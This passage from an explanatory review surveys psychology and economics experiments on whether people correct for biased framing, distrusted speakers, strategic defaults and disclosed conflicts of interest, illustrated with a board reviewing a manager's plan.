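People who consciously discount a message may not do so for long. Chan and Sengupta studied flattery in a shop's leaflet, where the motive was obvious. According to the abstract in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, people discounted the compliments, but their first, favourable reaction survived alongside the discounted opinion. The Hong Kong university HKUST (2010) summarises an experiment in which 54% of participants who chose immediately took a coupon from the flattering shop, compared with 80% of those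 who chose after a delay. If favourable wording works in the same way, a board that discounts a plan's wording on Monday may still be influenced by it when it votes on Thursday.

### What correction requires

In 1994, Wilson and Brekke set out what people need in order to correct a biased judgement. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, restate the conditions:

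- People must be aware that the bias has occurred.
- They must be motivated to correct it.
- They must know its direction and size.
- They must have enough control over their response to adjust it.

The correction fails if any one condition is not met. This may help explain why people adjusted too little in some of the forewarning studies in the survey that *Overcoming Bias* quotes.

Wilson and colleagues tested the conditions with anchoring, the tendency of a number people have just seen to pull their estimates towards it. Students looked at an arbitrary ID number and then estimated how many doctors the local phone book listed. In an experiment with 58 students, the researchers offered dinner for two for the most accurate answer to one question. Half the students knew it was the question about doctors, and the others thought it was a later question about varieties of rice. The ID number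 raised estimates in both groups, and the prize did not detectably reduce its effect.

The prize apparently made people feel less biased without reducing their bias. Those competing on the question about doctors thought the number had influenced them less than it influenced others, whereas those competing on the rice question thought it had influenced them more.

A larger experiment, with 408 students, used explicit warnings. The researchers correctly told some students that having a large number in mind would raise their estimates, and asked them not to let this happen. They wrongly told others that it would lower their estimates.

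| What students saw and heard | Average estimate of the number of doctors |
|---|---|
| No ID number | 219 |
| ID number, with a correct warning before the comparison | 487 to 539 |
| ID number, with a wrong warning | 641 |
| ID number, before any warning | 745 |

The range in the second row covers three versions of the correct warning. The excess over 219 was between 39% and 49% smaller among students who heard a correct warning than among those who had not yet heard one. These percentages are rough, because no two groups that saw a number differed significantly from each other. But all of those groups guessed significantly higher than the students who saw no number, so knowing that a bias existed and which way it ran was not enough to eliminate it.

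An arbitrary ID number contains no information about doctors, so the students should have ignored it completely. The board's task is harder, if anything, because the manager's wording may deserve some weight.

### Correcting for a bias that isn't there

Students who heard the wrong warning gave higher estimates than those who heard correct ones, as we would expect if people correct for what they believe the bias to be. That people correct in this way is the central idea of the flexible correction model, which Petty and Wegener developed in the 1990s. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) lists conditions for correction much like Wilson and Brekke's. People must look for a source of bias, find one, have a theory of its direction and size, and be motivated and able to act on that theory. The correction works if the theory is accurate. People who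 exaggerate the bias will over-correct, those who imagine one will create a new error, and those who get its direction wrong will make the bias worse.

Petty and colleagues tested the model on students at Ohio State University. In the first experiment, 120 students read a speech in favour of compulsory exams for final-year students. The speaker had worked at the rival University of Michigan. Before the speech, the students read an interview in which the speaker either praised Ohio State's students or called them less mature than Michigan's. Just before the students gave their opinions, the researchers told some of them not to let their view of the speaker influence them.

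Without the instruction, students' support for the exams was 0.18 on a standardised scale when they came from the likeable speaker and −0.35 when they came from the dislikeable one. With the instruction, support was −0.07 for the likeable speaker and 0.23 for the dislikeable one. The likeable speaker's advantage had slightly reversed, mainly because students became more favourable to the speaker who had insulted them. The instruction did not change how much the quality of the speaker's arguments mattered, so correcting for a speaker is different from reading the speech more carefully.

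The second experiment shows how a correction can backfire. Some of its 56 students had little reason or opportunity to think hard. They read that the exams might begin in ten years, and they had to remember a seven-digit number. Others read that the exams might begin next year, and had to remember only one digit. All the students read strong arguments, then rated the exams on a scale from −16 to 16.

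Without a correction instruction, the distracted students rated the exams 12.14 when the speaker was likeable and 6.00 when the speaker was not. The attentive students rated them 9.00 and 8.43, so the speaker hardly affected their ratings. When told to disregard the speaker, the attentive students corrected about as much as the distracted students did, even though they had little bias to correct, and the dislikeable speaker became the more persuasive one. The size of this reversal is very uncertain because each of the eight groups had only about seven students, though the first experiment points in the same direction.

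People can also lack the motivation to correct for a bias. Halfway through the experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously unbeaten Ohio State, so Petty and colleagues analysed the later sessions separately. Students tested after the defeat made less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, and the instruction had no effect on them. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a strong dislike that they consider justified. A board that feels a manager has misled it before might be just as unwilling to judge the manager's next plan fairly.

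Careful reading worked for the attentive students because the bias came from the speaker's manners, which had nothing to do with the arguments. A frame is part of the argument, so this result doesn't show that careful reading is a safer remedy for framing than deliberate correction. Petty and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which a pleasant mood biased people who thought hard about an advertisement by giving them more favourable thoughts about the product. A board that thinks hard about a plan's successes could be misled in the same way.

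### A busy approver and a favourable plan

Suppose an approver with twenty proposals to review before lunch reads in one of them that a plan "succeeds in 90% of cases". None of the correction experiments above used a frame like this, but Wilson and Brekke's conditions suggest where the approver is likely to go wrong.

The manager's stake should be fairly easy to notice. A proposal openly asks for approval, so it resembles flattery before a sale, which made even busy customers suspicious in Campbell and Kirmani's research. But to correct for the wording, the approver also has to realise that it has affected their own judgement, which is much less obvious. In the large anchoring experiment, students on average rated the effect of the number they had seen on their own answers as close to "no effect". Even those who reported no effect estimated 365 on average, compared with 219 among students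 who had seen no number.

Motivation varies with the approver's job and the importance of the plan, but the dinner prize suggests that more motivation would help little. The direction of the bias is easy to guess, since few people would expect talk of success to make a plan look worse. The ability to adjust depends mostly on time. Turning "succeeds in 90%" into "fails in 10%" takes a few seconds, but the approver has to remember to do it, and mental load disrupts this kind of step.

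The condition most likely to fail is knowing how large the bias is. Even an approver who is aware of the bias usually can't tell its size, because they have read only one version of the plan and will never find out how they would have rated it after reading the other. Published framing effects are little help, because they are averages over groups of people and vary from one decision to another.

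Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan deserves 60 out of 100, that the manager's choice of words reveals nothing about it, and that the favourable wording raises the approver's rating to 70. An approver who thinks the wording added 3 points will correct the rating to 67, and one who thinks it added 25 will correct it to 45. A colleague who has already worked out the failure rate may have rated the plan 60 despite the wording. If this colleague subtracts 10 points to be safe, the rating falls to 50, which penalises the manager for a bias the colleague never had.

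A busy approver who has had no warning will probably correct too little or not at all. Drawing attention to the manager's motives makes over-correction more likely, because the approver then has a reason to adjust but still doesn't know by how much.

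## Does a frame lose its force when the speaker is distrusted or has opposed interests?

An approver may know that wording sways people and that managers want approval, yet never connect the two. A few research groups have tested this directly by keeping the frame the same and changing the speaker. Some took away the speaker's freedom to choose the words, while others gave the speaker a reason to mislead or made the speaker seem untrustworthy. These changes are not quite the same as giving the speaker a stake in approval, but they come closer than compliments or arbitrary numbers do.

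### Frames that nobody chose

If people respond to a frame because they infer something from the speaker's choice of words, the effect should disappear when nobody chose the words. Leong tested this with 439 students, who imagined they were recruiting for a basketball team. They read that a player had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Some learned that a fellow recruiter had chosen the wording, and the others that a computer had picked it at random. They then rated the player's value to the team from 1 to 10.

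The students valued the player more if he had "made 40%", and it made no significant difference whether a recruiter or a computer had picked the words (p = 0.50). But the test was too imprecise to rule out a moderate discount. Leong's statistics imply that the difference between the two framing effects had a margin of error of about 80% of the average effect. The students also answered only one question about the player, so we can't tell whether they considered the computer's role and failed to correct for it, or never thought about it.

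Leong then limited the speaker's choice in a more natural way. Another 436 students imagined shopping with a friend who picks up some ground beef with a torn label and calls it "85% lean" or "15% fat". In some pictures of the label, both figures were legible. In others, the tear had removed the figure the friend did not mention. A friend who can see only "85% lean" reveals little by saying it, but the students still judged the beef leaner than when the friend said "15% fat". The tear did not significantly change the size of this effect.

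A further 381 students took part in a version that also included the opposite case, in which the friend stated the figure missing from the label. If the label shows only "15% fat" and the friend says "85% lean", the friend has made the effort to subtract, which ought to be a stronger hint. The framing effect was no larger than when the friend read out the only legible figure.

A board can face the same situation when the company's proposal form has a box for "success rate". Managers then cannot choose the frame, so the board should infer nothing from the positive wording. Leong's results suggest that the wording would influence the board anyway.

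The UK's Food Standards Agency funded research by Harris, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) on whether people can adapt to uninformative frames, published as *Testing the adaptability of people's use of attribute frame information*. Adam Harris later worked with Omid Ghasemi and Ben Newell on the six preregistered experiments (1,211 participants in total) that compared cooperating with competing speakers. Some of these experiments also limited the speaker's freedom to choose. This limit weakened the framing effect only occasionally, particularly when the same people responded both with and without it. Seeing both situations gives people a reason to ask what differs between them, but a board reading a single proposal has no such comparison.

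### An opponent in a guessing game

Listeners did much better when the speaker was working against them. Leong paired 146 students as speakers and listeners for a computer game about two cups of water. The speaker saw how full both cups were and told the listener either how full or how empty the target cup was. The listener, who could not see the other cup, had to guess which of the two was fuller. After each round, both students learned whether the guess was right.

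In the first 16 rounds, both students scored a point when the listener guessed correctly. In the next 16, the speaker scored only when the listener was wrong.

| | Interests aligned | Interests opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker uses "full" when the hidden cup is emptier | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker uses "full" when the hidden cup is fuller | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guesses "fuller" after "full" | 76% | 51% |
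| Listener guesses "fuller" after "empty" | 33% | 50% |

The frame moved listeners' guesses by 43 points when interests were aligned but by only 1 point when they were opposed, a discount of 98% (1 − 1/43). Listeners were right to discount the frame by about this much. Speakers were 49 points more likely to use "full" for the fuller cup when interests were aligned, but this gap disappeared when interests were opposed, so on average the wording gave listeners no information about which cup was the target.

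An average near zero could still hide some poor judgement, since it would also result if half the listeners had trusted the word and the other half had taken it to mean the opposite. Listeners were right in 54% of the opposed rounds, slightly above chance, so a few of them may have worked out their own partner's habits.

The 43 points are also an unusual baseline. Leong ran the cooperative game again with 49 new pairs and reversed the question, asking whether the hidden cup was fuller or emptier than the target cup. Pairs now used the usual code, where "full" means that the target cup is fuller, in 40% of rounds and the opposite code in another 40%. So some listeners in the original game had probably just matched their answer to the speaker's word, and the pairs had learned to make that work. Part of what vanished when interests became opposed was a convention the players had built up over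 16 rounds, not an everyday response to framing.

The game also measured only what listeners inferred, not how much they liked what they heard about. If a phrase like "succeeds in 90%" works partly through its pleasant associations, a board that draws no conclusions from the manager's words could still like the plan more because of them.

Ghasemi and colleagues help with this last worry because they studied preferences, using frames such as a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing. They found that competition weakened the framing effect even when each person met only one kind of speaker, so people do not have to experience a change from partner to opponent, as Leong's listeners did, to discount a frame. They did not show that competition eliminates the effect, and with about 200 people per experiment on average, the size of the discount is uncertain even if the reduction is consistent.

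Leong suspects that an opponent's motive mattered more than a computer's lack of one because people draw conclusions from frames too automatically to apply a fact they have only read about, whereas a game lets them use what they already know about cooperation. This is plausible, since everyone has dealt with rivals but almost nobody has dealt with a computer that chooses between "made" and "missed" at random. But unlike the vignettes, the game also gave players feedback, repeated practice and a score to improve, so the experiments cannot show which of these differences was responsible.

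### A speaker who always wants the same answer

The opponent in the cup game gains only when the listener is wrong, whereas a manager gains whenever the board approves, including when it is right to approve. The opponent has to be unpredictable, because a listener could learn as much from a speaker who always misled them as from one who always told the truth. The manager, however, can praise every plan. A favourable frame from either speaker is uninformative, but an admission of failure from the manager is still informative, as in the earlier example of the promoter.

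The best test with a speaker who is distrusted or has opposed interests involves defaults. In *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2013), 288 people played 50 rounds of a card game in a laboratory in Bonn. In each round, a decision maker saw either two or five of nine cards and had to say whether the nine contained more red or more black ones. Another player, the default setter, received a message about the majority colour that was right 80% of the time, then made "more red" or "more black" the default. The decision maker could accept the default or opt out at no cost, and earned 50 points for a correct answer.

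The experimenters varied how the default setter earned points. In one version, setters earned 50 points when the decision maker was right. In another, they earned 50 points whenever the decision maker answered "red", whatever the cards were. In a third, half the setters were of each type, and decision makers did not know which type they faced.

| What the default setter wanted | Default matched the setter's message | Decision maker accepted the default |
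|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 98% | 90% |
| A correct answer or "red", with equal chances | 75% | 74% |
| "Red", whatever the truth | 56% | 58% |

People also accept a default when it happens to agree with their own cards, so the fall in acceptance from 90% to 58% has to be adjusted to give a discount. Decision makers who looked only at their own cards would have accepted about 62% of the defaults from helpful setters and 52% of those from selfish ones. The default itself therefore raised acceptance by about 28 percentage points when the setter was helpful and by 6 or 7 when the setter was selfish, which is a discount of about 77%.

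Whether 77% was enough depends on how informative the selfish setters' defaults were. Selfish setters who received a "red" message set the red default 98.6% of the time, and those who received a "black" message still set it about seven times in eight. A red default therefore raised the chance that red was correct only from 50% to about 52%. Black defaults were rare but much more informative, giving black about a 74% chance of being correct.

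Decision makers whose own cards were right 69% or 77% of the time should therefore have rejected nearly all of the selfish setters' defaults that contradicted those cards, but they accepted about 20%. Altmann and colleagues found that these errors reduced the earnings of people whose information was about as good as the setter's. People with no useful information of their own still did better than they would have by guessing.

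The admissions seem to have come from honesty rather than confusion. Setters who scored higher on a personality scale of reluctance to manipulate others were more likely to reveal a "black" message. Mathematics grades and scores on a test of reflective thinking did not predict which setters revealed one.

The version with both types of setter most resembles a real proposal, since a board rarely knows how far a manager's interests differ from its own. Decision makers were again too trusting, by a similar margin. When a default contradicted their own moderately reliable cards, they accepted it 40% to 50% of the time, but under the researchers' model they should have accepted it 20% to 30% of the time.

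The feedback players got from seeing all the cards after every round does not explain the main result. Decision makers treated selfish and helpful setters very differently from the first few rounds, and acceptance of selfish setters' defaults fell only somewhat further with practice. A more important advantage was that decision makers knew exactly how the setter earned points, whereas a board seldom hears a summary of the manager's bonus scheme before it votes. The experimenters read out a summary of the rules, and players had to answer questions about them correctly before they could start.

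People are less wary of defaults than of recommendations, though the card game may give the opposite impression. *Communicating Through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025), the published version of the research, adds an experiment in which people were more likely to follow a default than to accept advice with equally good information. A manager who writes "we will start on Monday unless the board objects" may therefore meet less resistance than one who writes "we recommend starting on Monday". Ignorance of how firms behave doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a representative survey in the same article found that consumers commonly think defaults are set strategically.

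Suspicion of a default can also go too far. Brown and Krishna (2004), in *The Skeptical Shopper*, argue that a default makes consumers think about how sellers behave, which can push them away from the preselected option. For example, a shopper who sees that a computer shop has preselected the most expensive warranty might conclude that it is overpriced and reject a warranty that would have been worth buying. But this is not over-correction if the shop preselects only the warranties with the highest profit margins, because the default then gives useful information.

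### Speakers whom people distrust

In the games, players knew the speaker's interests but nothing about the speaker's character. Other experiments instead used speakers whom people had general reasons to trust or distrust. In *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* (McKenzie, Liersch and Sher, 2011), frames and defaults both had less effect when they came from a distrusted source, and the effect of defaults might even have reversed. Craig McKenzie also supervised Leong's research, which found that choosing the words at random does not weaken a frame, so both results come from the same laboratory.

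The best-known evidence comes from political science. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, Druckman (2001) proposed that people use frames as guidance, and accept them only from speakers who seem to know which considerations matter and can be trusted to say so. His proposal countered a worry among many political scientists that politicians could manipulate the public at will by framing issues.

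Druckman used emphasis frames to test whether a frame loses its force when the speaker is distrusted. In one experiment, 210 students read a statement about whether Congress should increase aid to the poor. It stressed either the help people in need would get or the cost to the government. The statement supposedly came from the website of either Colin Powell, the retired general, or Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy television talk show. A separate group had rated Powell's trustworthiness at 3.41 out of 5 and Springer's at 2.0.

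Students who read Powell's statement about people in need supported aid more strongly than those who read his statement about costs (p = 0.015). Springer's two statements produced a smaller, non-significant difference in the same direction (p = 0.29). In another experiment, 70 students read an article that presented a planned Ku Klux Klan rally on a university campus as a matter of either free speech or public safety. The frame significantly affected their tolerance of the rally when the article seemed to come from the *New York Times* (p = 0.02), but not when it seemed to come from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid (p = 0.47).

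Druckman concludes that a speaker needs credibility for framing to succeed, but the evidence is only suggestive. If opinions varied about equally within each group, the test statistics imply a framing effect of 0.43 standard deviations for Powell and 0.11 for Springer, a discount of about 75%. For the newspapers, the discount is close to 100%. But a significant effect for one speaker and an insignificant one for another do not show that the two effects differ. Comparing the effects directly gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.25 for the statements on aid and 0.15 for the articles on the rally. Pooling the two experiments gives about 0.09.

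Levine and Stephenson tested the same idea with students at one American and two Canadian universities, using statements about cuts to government programmes and about stem-cell research. For the cuts, the frame's effect on Americans' opinions differed significantly by source. Canadians' opinions depended on the source, but the frame alone had no significant effect. Results for the other measures were mixed.

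Even a clear difference between Powell's and Springer's effects would be hard to interpret, because the two differed in expertise and reputation as well as honesty, and neither had an obvious stake in students' views on aid. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess warn in *When Do Sources Persuade?* that most research takes a source's credibility as given, so other differences between sources may explain the results.

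The students may have discounted Springer's frames more than they should have. Aid costs money whoever mentions it, and a listener can often consider the point an emphasis frame raises on its merits without trusting the speaker. Some students may even have over-corrected. Those who read Springer's statement about costs thought more aid would be better for the government's budget than did those who read his statement about people in need. Druckman suggests that people may do the opposite of what an untrustworthy source implies, but this comparison included only 39 students, so the result may be a fluke.

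Equivalence frames are a cleaner test. *How Should Doctors Frame the Risk of a Vaccine's Adverse Side Effects?* (Juanchich, Sirota and Holford, 2023) reports four British experiments, run during the Covid-19 pandemic, that used something close to them. Participants imagined that their family doctor had offered them a vaccine and described side effects as "unlikely" or "a small probability". The doctor was either trustworthy, making eye contact and examining the patient competently, or untrustworthy, acting coldly and making mistakes.

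The results changed as the pandemic went on:

- In the first experiment, with 191 people, "unlikely" made people keener on the vaccine when it came from the trustworthy doctor and less keen when it came from the other one.
- In the second, with 453 people, the pattern was similar but not significant. People were more willing to have the vaccine if the doctor was trustworthy, whichever phrase the doctor used.
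- The third, with 451 people, took place after several European countries had suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine. Among people who were already vaccinated, "unlikely" worked better from both doctors. Among the unvaccinated, the trustworthy doctor did better with "a small probability", and the untrustworthy one with "unlikely".
- The fourth, with 464 people, involved a vaccine against an invented bacterium. "Unlikely" helped the trustworthy doctor and made almost no difference for the other. The contrast was significant only after the researchers adjusted for vaccination status and for how probable people thought side effects were.

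When Juanchich and colleagues combined all four experiments, they found no sign that trust changed the framing effect. After they excluded the unvaccinated people from the third experiment, the framing effect was 0.34 standard deviations with the trustworthy doctor and −0.07 with the untrustworthy one. This gives a discount of 121%, which would mean slight over-correction. But the effect with the untrustworthy doctor could plausibly be anywhere from −0.31 to 0.16, so even if 0.34 were exact, the discount could be anywhere from 53% to 191%.

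After looking at the data, the researchers split the third experiment by vaccination status and removed 269 people, the only participants in that experiment who faced a real choice. The news at the time was a good reason to treat them separately, but an approver who has heard bad news about similar plans may be more like them than like the people who stayed in the analysis.

The two phrases were not perfectly equivalent either, since in three of the experiments people thought "unlikely" implied a higher risk of side effects than "a small probability" did. The main limitation is that the untrustworthy doctor was rude and incompetent but had nothing to gain from the vaccination. Patients have reason to doubt whether such a doctor knows the risk. When a capable manager stands to earn a large bonus, the board can assume that the manager knows the facts, but not that the manager has described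 them impartially. An approver could easily discount what an incompetent person says and still be misled by a competent, friendly colleague with a lot to gain.

### Trusting one butcher and buying from another

The unvaccinated people were warier of the kind, competent doctor when the doctor called side effects "unlikely". A favourable frame can therefore damage trust as well as depend on it. *Framing, intentions, and trust-choice incompatibility* (Keren, 2007) found that a speaker can lose trust in this way and still make the sale.

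Participants considered two butchers who sold the same ground beef, one advertising it as "25% fat" and the other as "75% lean". Most people trusted the "25% fat" butcher more, but most said they would buy from the "75% lean" butcher. Keren found this "trust-choice incompatibility" in several experiments, with negative framing having more influence on whom people trusted and positive framing on what they chose.

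The judgement about trust makes sense. Keren thinks people infer different intentions from the two frames, and a butcher who mentions fat does not seem to be trying hard to make a sale. A board can believe a manager who volunteers a failure rate for the same reason. The judgement also shows that people can notice a speaker's motive from the wording alone, at least when they see both versions side by side.

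The purchase is harder to explain. The shoppers could see both labels, so they could work out that the beef was identical. Only the butchers would then differ, and the more trustworthy one was the safer choice for anything not on the label, such as freshness. A shopper who reasoned this way would have bought from the butcher who mentioned fat.

Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two people sold products with labels such as "70% lean" and "30% fat". Buyers generally preferred the product with the positive label, but the preference was weaker when the sellers were untrustworthy. Buyers therefore used trust in choosing a product, not only in judging the seller, but distrust did not cancel the appeal of the word "lean".

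This result is also valuable because the speakers were sellers, who gain from a sale, and because it concerns buyers' choices rather than their opinions of the speaker. Buyers only partly discounted the favourable frame. The researchers varied how trustworthy the sellers were but not how much they stood to gain, so we still don't know whether the profit motive alone would have made a difference.

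Alternatively, the "75% lean" butcher may not have lost much trust. People can trust one butcher more than another and still trust both enough to buy meat from them. "75% lean" is a normal label for beef, and few shoppers would consider it a trick. If this explanation is right, a more blatant tactic should reduce the seller's sales. The UCLA Anderson Review describes seven experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, on menus that include a decoy, an inferior option meant only to make a similar but better one look attractive. The decoy steers people towards the option the company wants to sell, but it also lowers their trust in the company, which can make them less interested in buying.

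These explanations are compatible. A pleasant word has some effect of its own, and only strong distrust outweighs it. On this account, a mildly flattering description is safer for a proposer than an obvious trick, because it makes approvers a little warier without changing what they approve.

Keren's experiments don't measure the size of the discount, because they had no neutral butcher for comparison. But a board member who behaved like these shoppers would say that a manager who quoted a plan's failure rate was more honest than a colleague who said a plan "succeeds in 90% of cases", and then vote for the colleague's plan.

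## Does it help when the adviser declares the conflict of interest?

A board can require managers to state what they stand to gain from approval, so it need not guess their motives as Keren's shoppers had to guess each butcher's from a label. Telling the recipient that an adviser or proposer has a stake is called disclosure. It is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, in which someone's personal interests are at odds with their professional duty. In the United States, for example, expert witnesses must reveal their fees, and estate agents who act for both the buyer and the seller must tell them so (Robertson, 2010, *Biased Advice*).

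People who know that an adviser has a stake are supposed to discount the advice. The experiments on anchoring and flattery suggest that this is hard to do properly. With disclosure, unlike in those experiments, the adviser also knows about the warning and may change the advice in response.

### Jars of coins

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure on 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some played estimators, who guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others played advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Before guessing, an estimator received a written suggestion from an anonymous adviser.

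Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess and nothing if they were more than $5 out. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes three versions of the advisers' pay. In one, advisers were paid on the same scale as the estimators. In the other two, they earned more the further the estimator overshot, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. In one of these two versions, the estimator also saw a disclosure of how the adviser was paid, printed in large bold type under the suggestion. All the advisers also wrote down a private estimate, earning up to $2 for accuracy, so the experimenters could measure how much each suggestion exaggerated.

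| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no disclosure | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers who gained from high guesses added about $3 to their private estimates when the estimator did not know how they were paid, and about $7 when the estimator did. Estimators seem to have responded to the warning. Their guesses were 25% below the advice with disclosure and 17% below it without, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). They would have had to go 30% below the advice to get back to the advisers' private estimates. Estimators earned about a fifth less with disclosure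 (p = 0.052), while advisers earned about a quarter more (p = 0.07).

Cain and colleagues conclude that people discount biased advice too little even when they know about the bias. Judging by the averages, inconsistent discounting was at least as much of a problem. The jars held $18.16 on average, and with disclosure the average guess was $18.14. This was partly luck, because people tended to underestimate the coins and the inflated advice offset that. But individual guesses missed by $6.69 on average, compared with $5.14 without disclosure, so many guesses must have been far too high and many others far too low. Estimators learned from the note which way the advice was probably wrong but not by how much, and they had little other information.

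Robertson repeated the estimators' half of the experiment online, using small photographs of jars. The advice came from the averages in the original experiment. Errors, measured against what unbiased advisers had thought the jars were worth, were $3.56 with unbiased advice ($3.41 in the original), $4.85 with biased advice and no disclosure ($4.52), and $6.49 with biased advice and disclosure ($6.20). This replicates the size of people's errors well, but it can't isolate the effect of disclosure on recipients, because those who saw the disclosure also received the more inflated advice.

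Robertson also asked some people to guess without an adviser, and they missed the true value by $11.65 on average. Their error was measured slightly differently from the other groups' errors, but not by enough to change the ranking, so even the most inflated advice was better than none. An estimator who ignored the adviser altogether because of the disclosure would have over-corrected.

### House prices

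Because coins in a jar are hard to value and few people have practice at it, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) used house prices instead in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. The 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which ranged from $175,000 to about $200,000. Estimators had a photograph, a map and a list of features. Advisers also had the tax valuation and the prices of similar houses nearby. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers who had to disclose their incentive wrote it by hand under their suggestion.

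Advisers who gained from high guesses exaggerated by $31,351 on average without disclosure and by $51,562 with it. Estimators guessed $11,216 below the advice without disclosure and $25,609 below it with disclosure, a significant increase. They therefore removed about 50% of the exaggeration with disclosure, up from about 36% without it. But because the exaggeration was much larger, their guesses were still about $26,000 too high, compared with about $20,000 without disclosure. Their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house (p < 0.05).

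If the advisers had kept exaggerating by $31,351 and the estimators had removed half of it, the remaining error would have been about $16,000, and disclosure would have helped. Disclosure did lead the estimators to discount better, though still not enough, but it also led the advisers to exaggerate more, which more than cancelled the benefit.

In the last two rounds, everyone learned what the previous house had sold for, but this did not significantly reduce the estimators' errors. Two rounds is very little practice, though, and the advisers were learning from the same feedback.

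Cain also describes a test in which the misleading number did not depend on the disclosure. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be artificially high, and others that the person wanted it to be low. A third group read that the figure was random, and a fourth got a vague warning like those in financial brochures. Accurate answers improved a student's chance of winning $100. The figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. The estimators in the house experiment may have done better because they had a packet of facts to use.

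### Why advisers exaggerate more

An adviser who expects the recipient to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate, which Cain and colleagues call strategic exaggeration. Disclosure may also ease the adviser's conscience, because a recipient who knows about the conflict can look after themselves. The researchers call this moral licensing.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarises two further studies from the 2011 article that looked at these explanations separately. The results on strategic exaggeration were mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice because of disclosure inflated it further, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected recipients to dismiss anything obviously exaggerated. Strategic exaggeration is also puzzling in theory, since an adviser who cares only about money has no reason to hold back before the disclosure.

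The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. Participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if the conflict of interest had been disclosed first. But they were judging what is acceptable, which doesn't show that a clearer conscience caused the inflated suggestions in the other experiments.

The evidence for licensing elsewhere in psychology is mixed. Most research on it concerns people who do something good, such as volunteering, and then feel free to behave badly. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis, offers an explanation for why many online studies failed to replicate the effect, and finds inconclusive evidence that private feelings, rather than concern for reputation, produce it. These findings don't count directly against Cain and colleagues, because a compulsory disclosure is hardly a good deed. They are still a reason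 for caution about the guilt explanation, since the coin-jar advisers were anonymous and had little reputation to protect.

### Trusting the adviser less and complying more

Disclosure can also change how it feels to reject advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited pairs of strangers in Pittsburgh. One of them, the chooser, was offered a die roll for small prizes and had to pick one of two prize lists. List A was clearly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. The other, the adviser, gave the chooser a sheet showing both lists and a recommendation, then watched the chooser decide.

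Most of the advisers had a conflict of interest, since they would get a roll of their own only if the chooser picked list B. Some had to write on the sheet that they would get nothing if the chooser picked A, "so it is in my interest that you choose die B". The others were not allowed to mention the conflict.

When the adviser disclosed the conflict, 76% of choosers took the worse list, compared with 42% when the adviser kept quiet. Yet the disclosure lowered their trust. Among choosers whose adviser recommended B, agreement that the adviser had put the chooser's interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. Discomfort at turning the recommendation down rose from 2.57 to 3.14.

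Choosers could see every prize, so ignorance can't explain this. Sah and colleagues compare the situation to meeting a beggar. Once both people know what the adviser wants, the recommendation becomes a request for a favour, which is awkward to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues add that refusing can look like an accusation. In a role-playing study, people listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. If the doctor mentioned a financial interest in it, they trusted the doctor less but said they would feel more uncomfortable declining, for fear of implying that the doctor was corrupt.

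Later experiments varied the prizes and the setting. The table shows the share of choosers with a conflicted adviser who took the worse list, whether or not the adviser recommended it.

| Situation | No disclosure | Adviser discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Original prizes | 42% | 76% |
| Larger prizes, including a $50 voucher | 30% | 75% |
| Only the adviser knows one of the prizes | 55% | 82% |
| Chooser decides after the adviser has left | 12% | 42% |
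| Chooser decides in front of the adviser | 21% | 71% |
| The same choosers, after a private chance to change their minds | 21% | 41% |

Privacy and the chance to reconsider greatly reduced the pressure but did not remove it. Even choosers who decided alone were much more likely to take the worse list when the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

It also helped if the disclosure came from someone else. In one experiment, 75% of choosers took the worse list when the adviser disclosed the conflict, and 53% did when a private note from the experimenters disclosed it. In another, 77% took it when the adviser disclosed the conflict, 60% when the experimenters' note did and the adviser knew about the note, and 43% when the adviser didn't know. Trust was about the same in all three groups, so the groups differed in how awkward it was to refuse.

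Neither of these experiments included choosers who received no disclosure. The lowest figures, 43% and 53%, are no lower than the 42% who took the worse list without disclosure in the first experiment, where the prizes were similar. A discreet warning from a third party may therefore avoid the harm of disclosure without improving choices.

Some choosers may have taken the worse list out of kindness, because it gave the adviser a prize. Sah and colleagues doubt this because choosers in the first experiment were less pleased with their choice after a disclosure, and because fewer took the worse list in private, where it would have helped the adviser just as much. Kindness may still explain part of the result, since 42% took the worse list even in private and the later experiments found no difference in how pleased choosers were. The wording of the disclosure may matter too, because it ends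 "it is in my interest that you choose die B", which is closer to a plea than most legal notices are.

These experiments did not replicate the finding that disclosure worsens advice. Across the four that compared disclosure with silence, advisers recommended the worse list 79% of the time in both conditions. They may have had less room to react than the coin-jar advisers, who could always name a higher figure. One hint of moral licensing came from the first experiment, in which advisers who had won a roll of their own could choose either list. Among advisers who had recommended B, 62% of those who had disclosed their conflict took the better list, compared with 33% of those who had not. In the experiment with larger prizes, the difference was smaller and not significant.

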